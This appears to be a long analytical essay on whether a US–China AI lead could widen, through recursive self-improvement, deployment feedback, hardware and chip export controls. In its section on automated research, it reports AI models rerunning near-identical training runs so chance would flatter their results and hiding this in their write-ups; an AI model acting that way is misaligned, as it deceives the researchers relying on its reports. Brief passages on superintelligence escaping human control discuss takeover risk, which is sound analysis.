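The waiting models assume that both sides will interpret new evidence similarly. Yildiz's review cites his work with Daron Acemoglu and Victor Chernozhukov, in which a slight change in people's starting assumptions about what evidence means can make their beliefs diverge. This seems a serious problem for AI, where observers have already drawn opposite lessons from DeepSeek's R1. A strong new Chinese model might convince Chinese officials that the gap is closing and American officials that export controls need tightening. If both governments understood that they would go on disagreeing, they would have a reason to settle, according to the immediate-agreement result. The worst case is probably two governments that keep expecting to persuade each other and never do.

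The models also assume that each side knows what the other believes. But a government that says it is waiting for better evidence may be buying time for its own AI to improve, and its rival may not be able to tell. Yildiz describes a result by Nageeb Ali that even permanent optimism can cause delay when there are three or more bargainers, though the delay becomes negligible if they can make offers often enough.

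Finally, most of these models treat the trend as outside the two states' control, but in practice the states can bargain over it. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't agree to limit its future power, as states do when they accept demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. Chadefaux shows that a shift in power never leads to war if both sides are fully informed and can negotiate over the sources of their power. But domestic politics and third parties can make such negotiations not worth pursuing. Limits on chips or computing power would be the nearest equivalent in AI, but to use them this way, the two governments would need some idea of what makes a lead grow.

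## How recursive self-improvement could widen a lead

AI systems already help build other AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one case at the US company OpenAI. After Luna's initial training, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol ran the next stage, which gives a model specific skills and behaviours. A researcher gave Sol a fairly vague prompt, and Sol had to find the right settings, choose suitable chips, launch the training and check that it was running properly.

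This is only part of a self-improvement loop, because Luna is a smaller model than Sol. The loop is complete only when AI systems help build something better than themselves. If the leader reaches that point first, how far it pulls ahead depends on whether the extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Returns to research effort

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if nobody built any more chips, which they call a *software intelligence explosion*. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that AI labs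 have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The *returns to research effort*, usually written r, show which force is stronger. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Efficiency means how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run.

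The table below shows what follows if the first doubling after automation takes six months.

| Returns (r) | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.5 | Four times as much | 6, 12, 24, 48 |

In every row, each doubling of efficiency provides twice as many researchers for the next one. When r is 2, the next doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research as the last, so it arrives sooner. When r is 0.5, it needs four times as much, so it takes twice as long. With r at 2, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 21 months, so software would have to reach its limits at some point and progress would stop accelerating.

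Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, labs will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress could immediately become much faster, whatever the value of r. The value of r would then determine whether progress kept accelerating or gradually slowed down.

### What the estimates of r imply

A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Eth and Davidson measured inputs by the number of human researchers and found that efficiency had probably grown faster, which puts r above 1. In the later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden add limits to how good software can get. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into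 one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years.

The follower's lag would then represent much more progress than it does now. If three years of progress took one year, a seven-month lag would equal 21 months of progress at the old pace. If ten years of progress took one year, the same lag would equal almost six years.

Tadepalli is less confident about an explosion and divides progress into two parts: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, how much research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires fast enough progress on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more tasks.

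For capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks, based on how long they take humans, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling in the simple model above would take only about 4% less time than the one before.

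An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so two governments could both accept Tadepalli's model and reach almost opposite forecasts by choosing different estimates. That disagreement would be much larger than the 25 percentage points that were enough to prevent a deal in the earlier example, though an explosion isn't the same thing as a widening lead.

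### One lag, two gaps

Two governments could even agree on r and still describe the lead differently. In the following example, software efficiency doubles every six months and the follower is six months behind, so the leader's software is twice as efficient. In month 0, the leader automates its research, and its efficiency starts to double every month and a half. The follower automates its research six months later and gets the same speedup. When either state reaches an efficiency of 16, its easy gains run out and its efficiency goes back to doubling every six months.

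| Month | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 times | 6 months |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 16 times | 6 months |
| 9 | 22.6 | 4 | 5.7 times | 6 months |
| 12 | 32 | 16 | 2 times | 6 months |

In month 6, the follower's officials can correctly say that they are six months behind, as they always have been, and the leader's officials can correctly say that their advantage has grown from twofold to sixteenfold. When the lag is constant, the capability gap is the progress the leader made in the last six months, so it widens when the leader accelerates and narrows when the leader slows down.

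In the table, the gap shrinks back to twofold because the leader slows down first. If the easy gains had not run out, both states would have kept doubling every month and a half, and the gap would have stayed at sixteenfold. With returns above 1, the gap would have kept widening even though the lag never changed.

The result is very different if something, such as a treaty or a chip shortage, slows both states on the same date. Suppose that in month 6 both go back to doubling every six months. The leader then stays sixteen times ahead. The follower's *catch-up time*, the time it would need to draw level if the leader stopped, is four doublings, or two years. The follower's lag also grows, reaching two years when it gets to the leader's month-6 level.

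The date of such a treaty would therefore matter a great deal. If the easy gains run out as they do in the table, a follower that signs in month 6 locks in a sixteenfold gap, while one that signs in month 12 locks in a twofold gap. The follower would therefore prefer to wait, and the leader would prefer to sign in month 6. But if returns are above 1, the follower loses by waiting, so it would want to sign early and the leader would want to delay.

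The example also assumes that the two states have the same chips and that the follower gets no help from the leader's work. In practice, the leader could use its better AI to earn and invest more, and the follower might start from a copy of the leader's newest model.

### Whether experiments need more chips

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Researchers could, for example, design experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If this works well enough, an intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the extra researchers soon run out of computing power for their tests.

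Whitfill and Wu studied how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers can replace each other quite easily. Whitfill and Wu estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between them at 2.58, and any value above 1 means that the two are substitutes.

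But frontier models also became much larger over those years, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model, the price of each one had risen faster than wages. Their estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would produce no progress.

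They don't say which estimate is right, and the data are thin, with only 27 yearly observations. They also had to assume, from a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed.

Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways round the problem, because better algorithms have let labs run experiments with less compute in the past. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where a better algorithm also makes the frontier model more powerful by the same proportion, so a lab can still run only the same number of experiments near the frontier. Unless AI becomes better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the leader's advantage will therefore depend less on the quality of its automated researchers and more on its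 supply of chips.

Tadepalli's 49% doesn't include this problem, because the model behind it only counts the computing power used to run automated researchers. It also leaves out the computing power needed to train new AI systems, and each training run can take months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data as another possible bottleneck, but cites an argument that most algorithmic progress makes better use of the data labs already have.

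### Tasks that AI does badly

Even very fast AI can be held up by the tasks it can't do. If researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half can't be sped up at all, making coding instant will at most double their output. A commenter worked this out in a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, who studies how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic.

Some of the remaining work may be the most valuable. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), compares AI research to picking apples that AI can reach only up to a certain height. One AI-based method made a piece of code used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said the method used a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but executed it better. By contrast, Muon, a human invention from 2024,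 came from original research into how models learn. It cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21% in a public speed contest.

If AI can make only the easier discoveries, the leader will make them first and then slow to the pace of its human researchers. The follower will make the same discoveries later, and the gap will narrow, as in the second half of the table.

### Why past returns may be too high

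Estimates of r based on past progress may also be too high. Some new techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it and by a factor of four once training runs are a thousand times larger. An estimate of r based on the fourfold gain would be too high for a fixed stock of chips, because the extra gain appeared only as chips were added.

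Davidson concludes that the bias is real but probably small, because AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. This is partly a guess about what the companies do internally. Davidson asks them to publish the figures that would settle it.

### Can AI do research on its own?

Two tests in 2026 gave AI systems a whole research project, and no system succeeded in either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips (GPUs).

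On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and they disclosed little or none of this in their write-ups.

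Newer models had evidently learned about the human method during training, which should have made the task much easier. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, partly rebuilt the method but fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. The test covers only one discovery, and they add that recent models do far better on it than models would have a year earlier.

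In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests involve tasks where success is easy to check, and that AI research often isn't like that. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a digest of AI research, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. The results scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what a publishable result would look like and were poor at abandoning an approach that wasn't working.

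These results count against the idea that the loop was already running without people in the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence about the lead, because a lab can speed up its researchers without replacing them.

### Is AI speeding up the labs?

The most direct evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings. Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the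 pace from rising further.

METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. The evidence that it happened is stronger than the evidence about its cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

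If efficiency progress doubled in speed, and the follower sped up only when it reached the level at which the leader had, the six-month lag in the earlier example would amount to a fourfold gap instead of a twofold one. That would be a real increase in the lead, though much less than sixteenfold.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. The measure is *log-perplexity*, or *loss*, and lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

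In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these data, which cover 13 models tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

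The sevenfold speedup is in how fast loss improved, which is only part of AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models got much better by other means. So part of the sudden change is a return to progress in an area that had stalled. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurement, including the small amount of test data and a change in how newer models divide text into pieces.

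Broader measures don't show the same break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures differ because models vary in how much they benefit from producing longer answers. Even if loss really did start falling faster, that wouldn't show that AI caused it, since the company could also have used more chips or had better ideas.

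### Does faster research favour the leader?

None of this evidence compares the United States with China. METR studied one American company, and OpenAI published data about itself. To show that self-improvement is widening the lead, someone would also need to measure how much AI speeds up research in Chinese labs, and find that the speedup is smaller or comes later than in American labs.

The leader's labs can use models that they have not released, so their researchers may be working with better AI than anyone else can buy or copy. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include such models. Anthropic's decision to withhold METR's evidence also suggests that it knows things about automating research that its rivals don't. But Anthropic withheld the evidence because it thought that publishing it would help those rivals, so a leak could help a follower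 too.

METR's findings may also have an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up AI research. In a 2026 comment on them, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, but at different times. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length and AI agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic did so in late 2025 and caught up with OpenAI as a result. If AI assistance had added to the earlier improvement, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, to about four times its original pace. It hasn't, so Anthropic may simply have mastered large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

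METR sees Anthropic's acceleration as an early sign of a compounding lead, while nostalgebraist sees it as a follower closing the gap by adopting a leader's method. METR had access to internal data that nostalgebraist has not seen, which is a good reason to give its judgement more weight. But foreign governments can't see the data either. American officials could learn what the data contain and become more confident that the lead will grow, while Chinese officials would have no reason to change their minds.

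### From faster progress to decisive advantage

Some people in the industry expect a large capability gap to let the leader impose its terms on everyone else, though this wouldn't follow automatically. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a lasting monopoly on power, and that its rivals would have reason to sabotage its projects before that happened.

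Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, since even a much weaker state can deter an attack if it can retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways some analysts think superintelligence could remove this obstacle. Superintelligence might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing could get through.

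They also report doubts. Fearon argues that such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Sceptics add that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production before it can change anything. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) had already questioned whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

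The sixteenfold example supports the sceptics if progress slows as it does in the table. The leader's software is more than eight times as efficient as the follower's for only four months. That might be long enough for a damaging cyberattack, but it seems far too short to build and deploy a national missile defence. The case for decisive advantage is much stronger if returns stay above 1 for a long time, because the gap then keeps growing while the leader builds the factories. It is also stronger if the leader can use its advantage to stop the follower's research, for instance by sabotaging its data centres. A six-month lag would then be enough for a decisive advantage, even if the follower would otherwise have caught up.

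The leader might also fail to control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race encourages both states to neglect safety, and that a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself become dominant. A government that takes this risk seriously should expect less from winning the race, which lowers its reservation value and makes a deal easier to reach.

A lead of a few months could give a state a decisive advantage, but this seems unlikely without a long software explosion. A follower still can't safely ignore the possibility. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken. A leader that talks up its coming dominance to get better terms could therefore frighten the follower into attacking.

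## How deployment, money and chips can widen a lead

An AI lead could also grow through ordinary economic success. When companies use AI widely, they earn more from it and learn how to improve it. The earnings pay for chips and data centres, which let them use still more AI. Sytsma's model of two competing economic blocs combines this feedback with the self-improvement described in the previous section.

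Sytsma uses *decisive economic advantage* for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in income, and it would not necessarily let a state impose its terms on others.

### Three gaps that feed each other

T is the technology gap, or how much better the leader's AI is. D is the deployment gap, or how much more work AI does in the leader's economy. H is the hardware gap, or how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. Together they determine Y, the income gap. Sytsma measures all four gaps on a logarithmic scale, where zero means parity. Doubling a gap on this scale squares the lead, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold.

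Each year, the gaps change as follows:

change in T = φ + λ_T × T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

change in D = ξ + ρ × T + λ_D × D − τ × (D − H, if D is larger)

change in H = ψ + μ × Y + λ_H × H

Sytsma uses the terms φ, ξ and ψ to give the leader a head start in research, adoption and supply chains. They apply for three months to two years and then fade.

The three λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. If λ_T is −0.2, the technology gap shrinks by almost a fifth a year as the follower copies the leader's methods. If λ_T is positive, the gap grows because better AI speeds up the leader's research more than copying helps the follower, as might happen under recursive self-improvement.

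The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. β measures how much companies learn from running AI at scale, which gives them data and experience. ρ measures how much easier better AI is to deploy. μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. τ measures how strongly hardware limits the deployment gap, because a state can't keep running ten times as much AI as its rival on only twice the hardware.

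### Two leads, one that closes and one that grows

Suppose that both sides have all the hardware they need. The lead then shrinks if two conditions hold:

λ_T + λ_D < 0 and λ_T × λ_D > β × ρ

The first condition means the two gaps tend, on balance, to close by themselves. The second means this tendency outweighs the boost each gap gives the other. If either condition fails, even a tiny lead grows.

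In one of Sytsma's numerical examples, called the *scaling wall*, λ_T and λ_D are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The gaps close quickly on their own (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625) and do little to widen each other (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005). Once the head start is over, the lead halves in about four years, so a fourfold advantage becomes twofold.

In the *development flywheel*, λ_T and λ_D are both −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far larger than the product of λ_T and λ_D, 0.04, so the lead doubles in about one year. A twofold advantage becomes fourfold after a year and sixteenfold after two.

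Neither condition includes the size of the lead. Two governments can therefore agree on today's gap and still disagree about whether it will grow or shrink, because that depends on quantities such as β and ρ that nobody has measured.

Strong feedback could even help the follower. Suppose the leader's AI is twice as good, but the follower's economy uses three times as much AI. With the flywheel's numbers and no hardware limits on either side, the follower would learn enough from use to take the technology lead within a year.

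The United States may not be ahead in deployment as it is in models. The US bank JPMorganChase puts the United States ahead in frontier models and advanced computing, but it also points to China's low-cost models, vast energy infrastructure and aggressive push to spread AI through its economy. However, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, says that relatively few Chinese companies use cloud computing, which makes upgrades and new AI tools harder to roll out. American officials who expect deployment to widen their lead should at least check which country is deploying faster.

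### When hardware runs short

The flywheel can't double the lead every year for long, because the leader's deployment soon outruns its hardware. Deployment then helps only as far as the hardware allows, and the lead grows if:

β × μ > λ_T × (λ_H + μ)

The left side represents a loop in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. In Sytsma's flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λ_H is −0.2. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead still grows, but it now takes about four and a half years to double.

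A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader but doesn't necessarily let the follower catch up. The leader can use its higher income to add capacity faster than the follower can afford to, an advantage Sytsma calls a *hardware moat*. This moat can protect the lead even if AI methods spread fairly freely.

### The simulations

Because most of these values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of them. β and ρ could each be anything from 0 to 1. μ ranged from roughly today's spending on AI infrastructure to a wartime effort costing a tenth of national income. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

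The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Lead closes | Lead grows, but income gap stays below hundredfold | Income gap reaches hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

The lead closes in roughly a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start. A longer head start makes the leads that grow more extreme, but it doesn't make leads grow more often. The leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades to go from parity to a hundredfold gap.

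Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ_T). The hardware loop drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove only two. According to Sytsma, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

### What the percentages depend on

These percentages are shares of the sampled assumptions, so they don't give the probability that an AI lead will grow. The most important assumption is the range for λ_T. Sytsma drew values evenly from −0.30 to 0.5, so about five in eight were positive. In this model a positive λ_T always makes the lead grow, so most of the growing leads follow directly from the choice of range.

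When the runs are split by λ_T, about 78% of the roughly 2,500 with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 without it, only 5% or 6% did, and the lead closed in more than half. A government that doubts that technology reinforces itself could therefore accept all three equations and still expect the lead to erode.

The top of the range also depends on a guess about how much of a speedup the leader keeps, which the two governments dispute. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress, and assumed that the leader would keep a quarter of the speedup after the follower had copied the rest. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the same calculation would put the top of the range at about 0.1, and only a quarter of the draws would include self-reinforcement, instead of five in eight.

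Many of the growing leads are also small. In runs where the lead grew without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average, which would be an advantage but hardly dominance.

The model also assumes, in the leader's favour, that copying closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however far behind the follower is. In practice, a follower that is far behind has more to copy, and older methods are often easier to learn. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up were easier for followers that are further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that grow without limit in the model would eventually level off, though at a very large size.

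By contrast, the treatment of hardware may favour the follower. Every run assumes that the hardware gap tends to close by itself, at a rate based on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. A follower that can't buy the machines needed to make advanced chips might take much longer to close it.

Sytsma also leaves out allies, trade between the two blocs and the possibility of losing control of AI, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the last assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing would probably change. The simulations show which disagreements matter most, but they are not a sound basis for choosing between two governments' forecasts.

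### What a follower can do once it is behind

Sytsma next took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond when the income gap reached fivefold. One response, *full-stack denial*, slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. The other, *ecosystem containment*, limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

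| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | Under 1% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | Under 1% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | Under 1% | 19% |

The columns differ greatly, although the last one covers only about 80 runs, so its figures are imprecise. Denial works when the lead depends on money and hardware, because it breaks the loop that connects them, but it does much less when better AI directly produces better AI. Even when the follower acted early and forcefully, denial prevented a hundredfold gap in only about a quarter of the runs with self-reinforcing technology.

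It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. Full-stack denial closely resembles current US policy toward China, and it requires control over something the rival must buy. China has some leverage of this kind because it controls critical points in the hardware supply chain, according to JPMorganChase.

Sytsma finds that early action generally works better than stronger action later. A follower that waits for convincing evidence that the lead is growing may by then have lost much of its ability to stop the growth, and with it much of its bargaining power. A follower that sees even a moderate chance that the lead will grow therefore has a reason to negotiate early, unlike one that is sure it will catch up.

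### Controls on rented chips

The leader can also change the hardware gap through policy, and its companies start from a strong position. According to CSIS, Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the global cloud infrastructure market, and America's deep capital markets help fund large, long-term investments in data centres. Market share is only a rough guide to AI hardware, though, because cloud companies also sell storage and ordinary computing.

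The US rule that restricts Chinese companies from renting advanced chips overseas took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The requirement applies worldwide.

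The threshold is 12 million units on the scale that US export rules use for chip performance, or roughly 760 H200s going by the chip's specifications. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions.

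The rule could substantially slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

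If Moonshot released models less often, its average lag would grow. Suppose each new model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out, which is about the estimate for Kimi K3. With six months between releases, Moonshot's best model would be 11 months behind just before the next one arrived, and eight months behind on average. With a year between releases, those figures would be 17 and 11 months. This three-month increase in the average assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier as before, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips. China's overall lag might grow by less, because other labs would release models in between.

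Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. If that is the total lag, it is only two months longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the past average and well within the past range. So the rule might slow Chinese labs considerably without producing a lag that looks unusual.

Some of the data-centre capacity that Chinese labs lose may also go to the leader. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand. But a shortage also gives Chinese labs more reason to use computing power efficiently. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models about three or four times as large. If that is right, better design could make up for part of the shortage.

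### China's own chips

How long the controls matter depends largely on when Chinese chips can replace American ones. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thought this was probably many years away. Ahmed lists "maturing chip stacks" among the pressures on Chinese labs, which presumably means Chinese chips and their software are improving but not yet good enough. China's energy supply should help it run large numbers of weaker chips, but making them is still a problem.

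In Sytsma's model, progress on Chinese chips would make λ_H more negative. The simulations use values from −0.37, at which the hardware gap would halve on its own in about two years, to −0.1, at which it would take about seven. That difference can change the forecast from a shrinking lead to a growing one. Suppose hardware is in short supply, λ_T is −0.2, β is 0.6 and μ is 0.05 (illustrative figures, not Sytsma's). The lead then halves in about nine years if the follower's chips improve quickly, but doubles in about 11 if they improve slowly.

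If a Chinese government trusted its chip industry and an American government shared Bessent's view, the two could therefore make opposite forecasts even if they agreed on everything else in the model. But they could bargain over this part of the trend, because the United States can decide how many chips to license. The leader would have to weigh any promise of steady access to chips against the lead it expected to give up.

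### Do bigger computers keep buying a bigger lead?

More hardware will widen a lead only if it keeps producing a useful advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage will eventually shrink. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training a model with one that starts at the same level and increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit as chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year. The small developer's effective computing power therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the large developer's 14-fold.

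The comparison uses loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Part of the loss is unavoidable, and the rest falls slowly as effective computing power, C, increases:

gap in loss = A × (C_small^−0.155 − C_large^−0.155)

Here A is a constant. Ten times as much computing power removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss, so the large developer gains less and less from its extra spending. Meanwhile, cheaper computing and better algorithms keep helping the small one. With these numbers, the gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. By year ten, the large developer spends about 340,000 times as much on each model, but its advantage in loss is less than half its peak. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap peaks at about ten years.

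China's labs don't have a fixed budget, so on this theory their gap in loss should be smaller and peak sooner. The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models' test scores had moved closer to those of the best models, but the gap between fixed-size models and the best seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from their own data, or to contests that a small advantage can decide.

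Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, that whether the gap between developers closes depends on what people want from AI. They prove that if a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually disappears even if one developer's computing power keeps growing faster. The gap can last or grow forever on scores without a maximum.

An example with invented error rates shows how one change in technology can look like both. Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong.

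| | Error rate per step | Success on a five-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, at first | 1% | 95.1% | 69 steps |
| Leader, at first | 0.1% | 99.5% | 693 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.5% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.995% | About 69,300 steps |

The leader's advantage has shrunk from more than four percentage points to half a point on the short task, but has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold on long tasks. A business that wants AI for short, routine jobs would soon have little reason to pay for the leader's model, while a laboratory that wants AI to run a year-long research project would have more reason than before.

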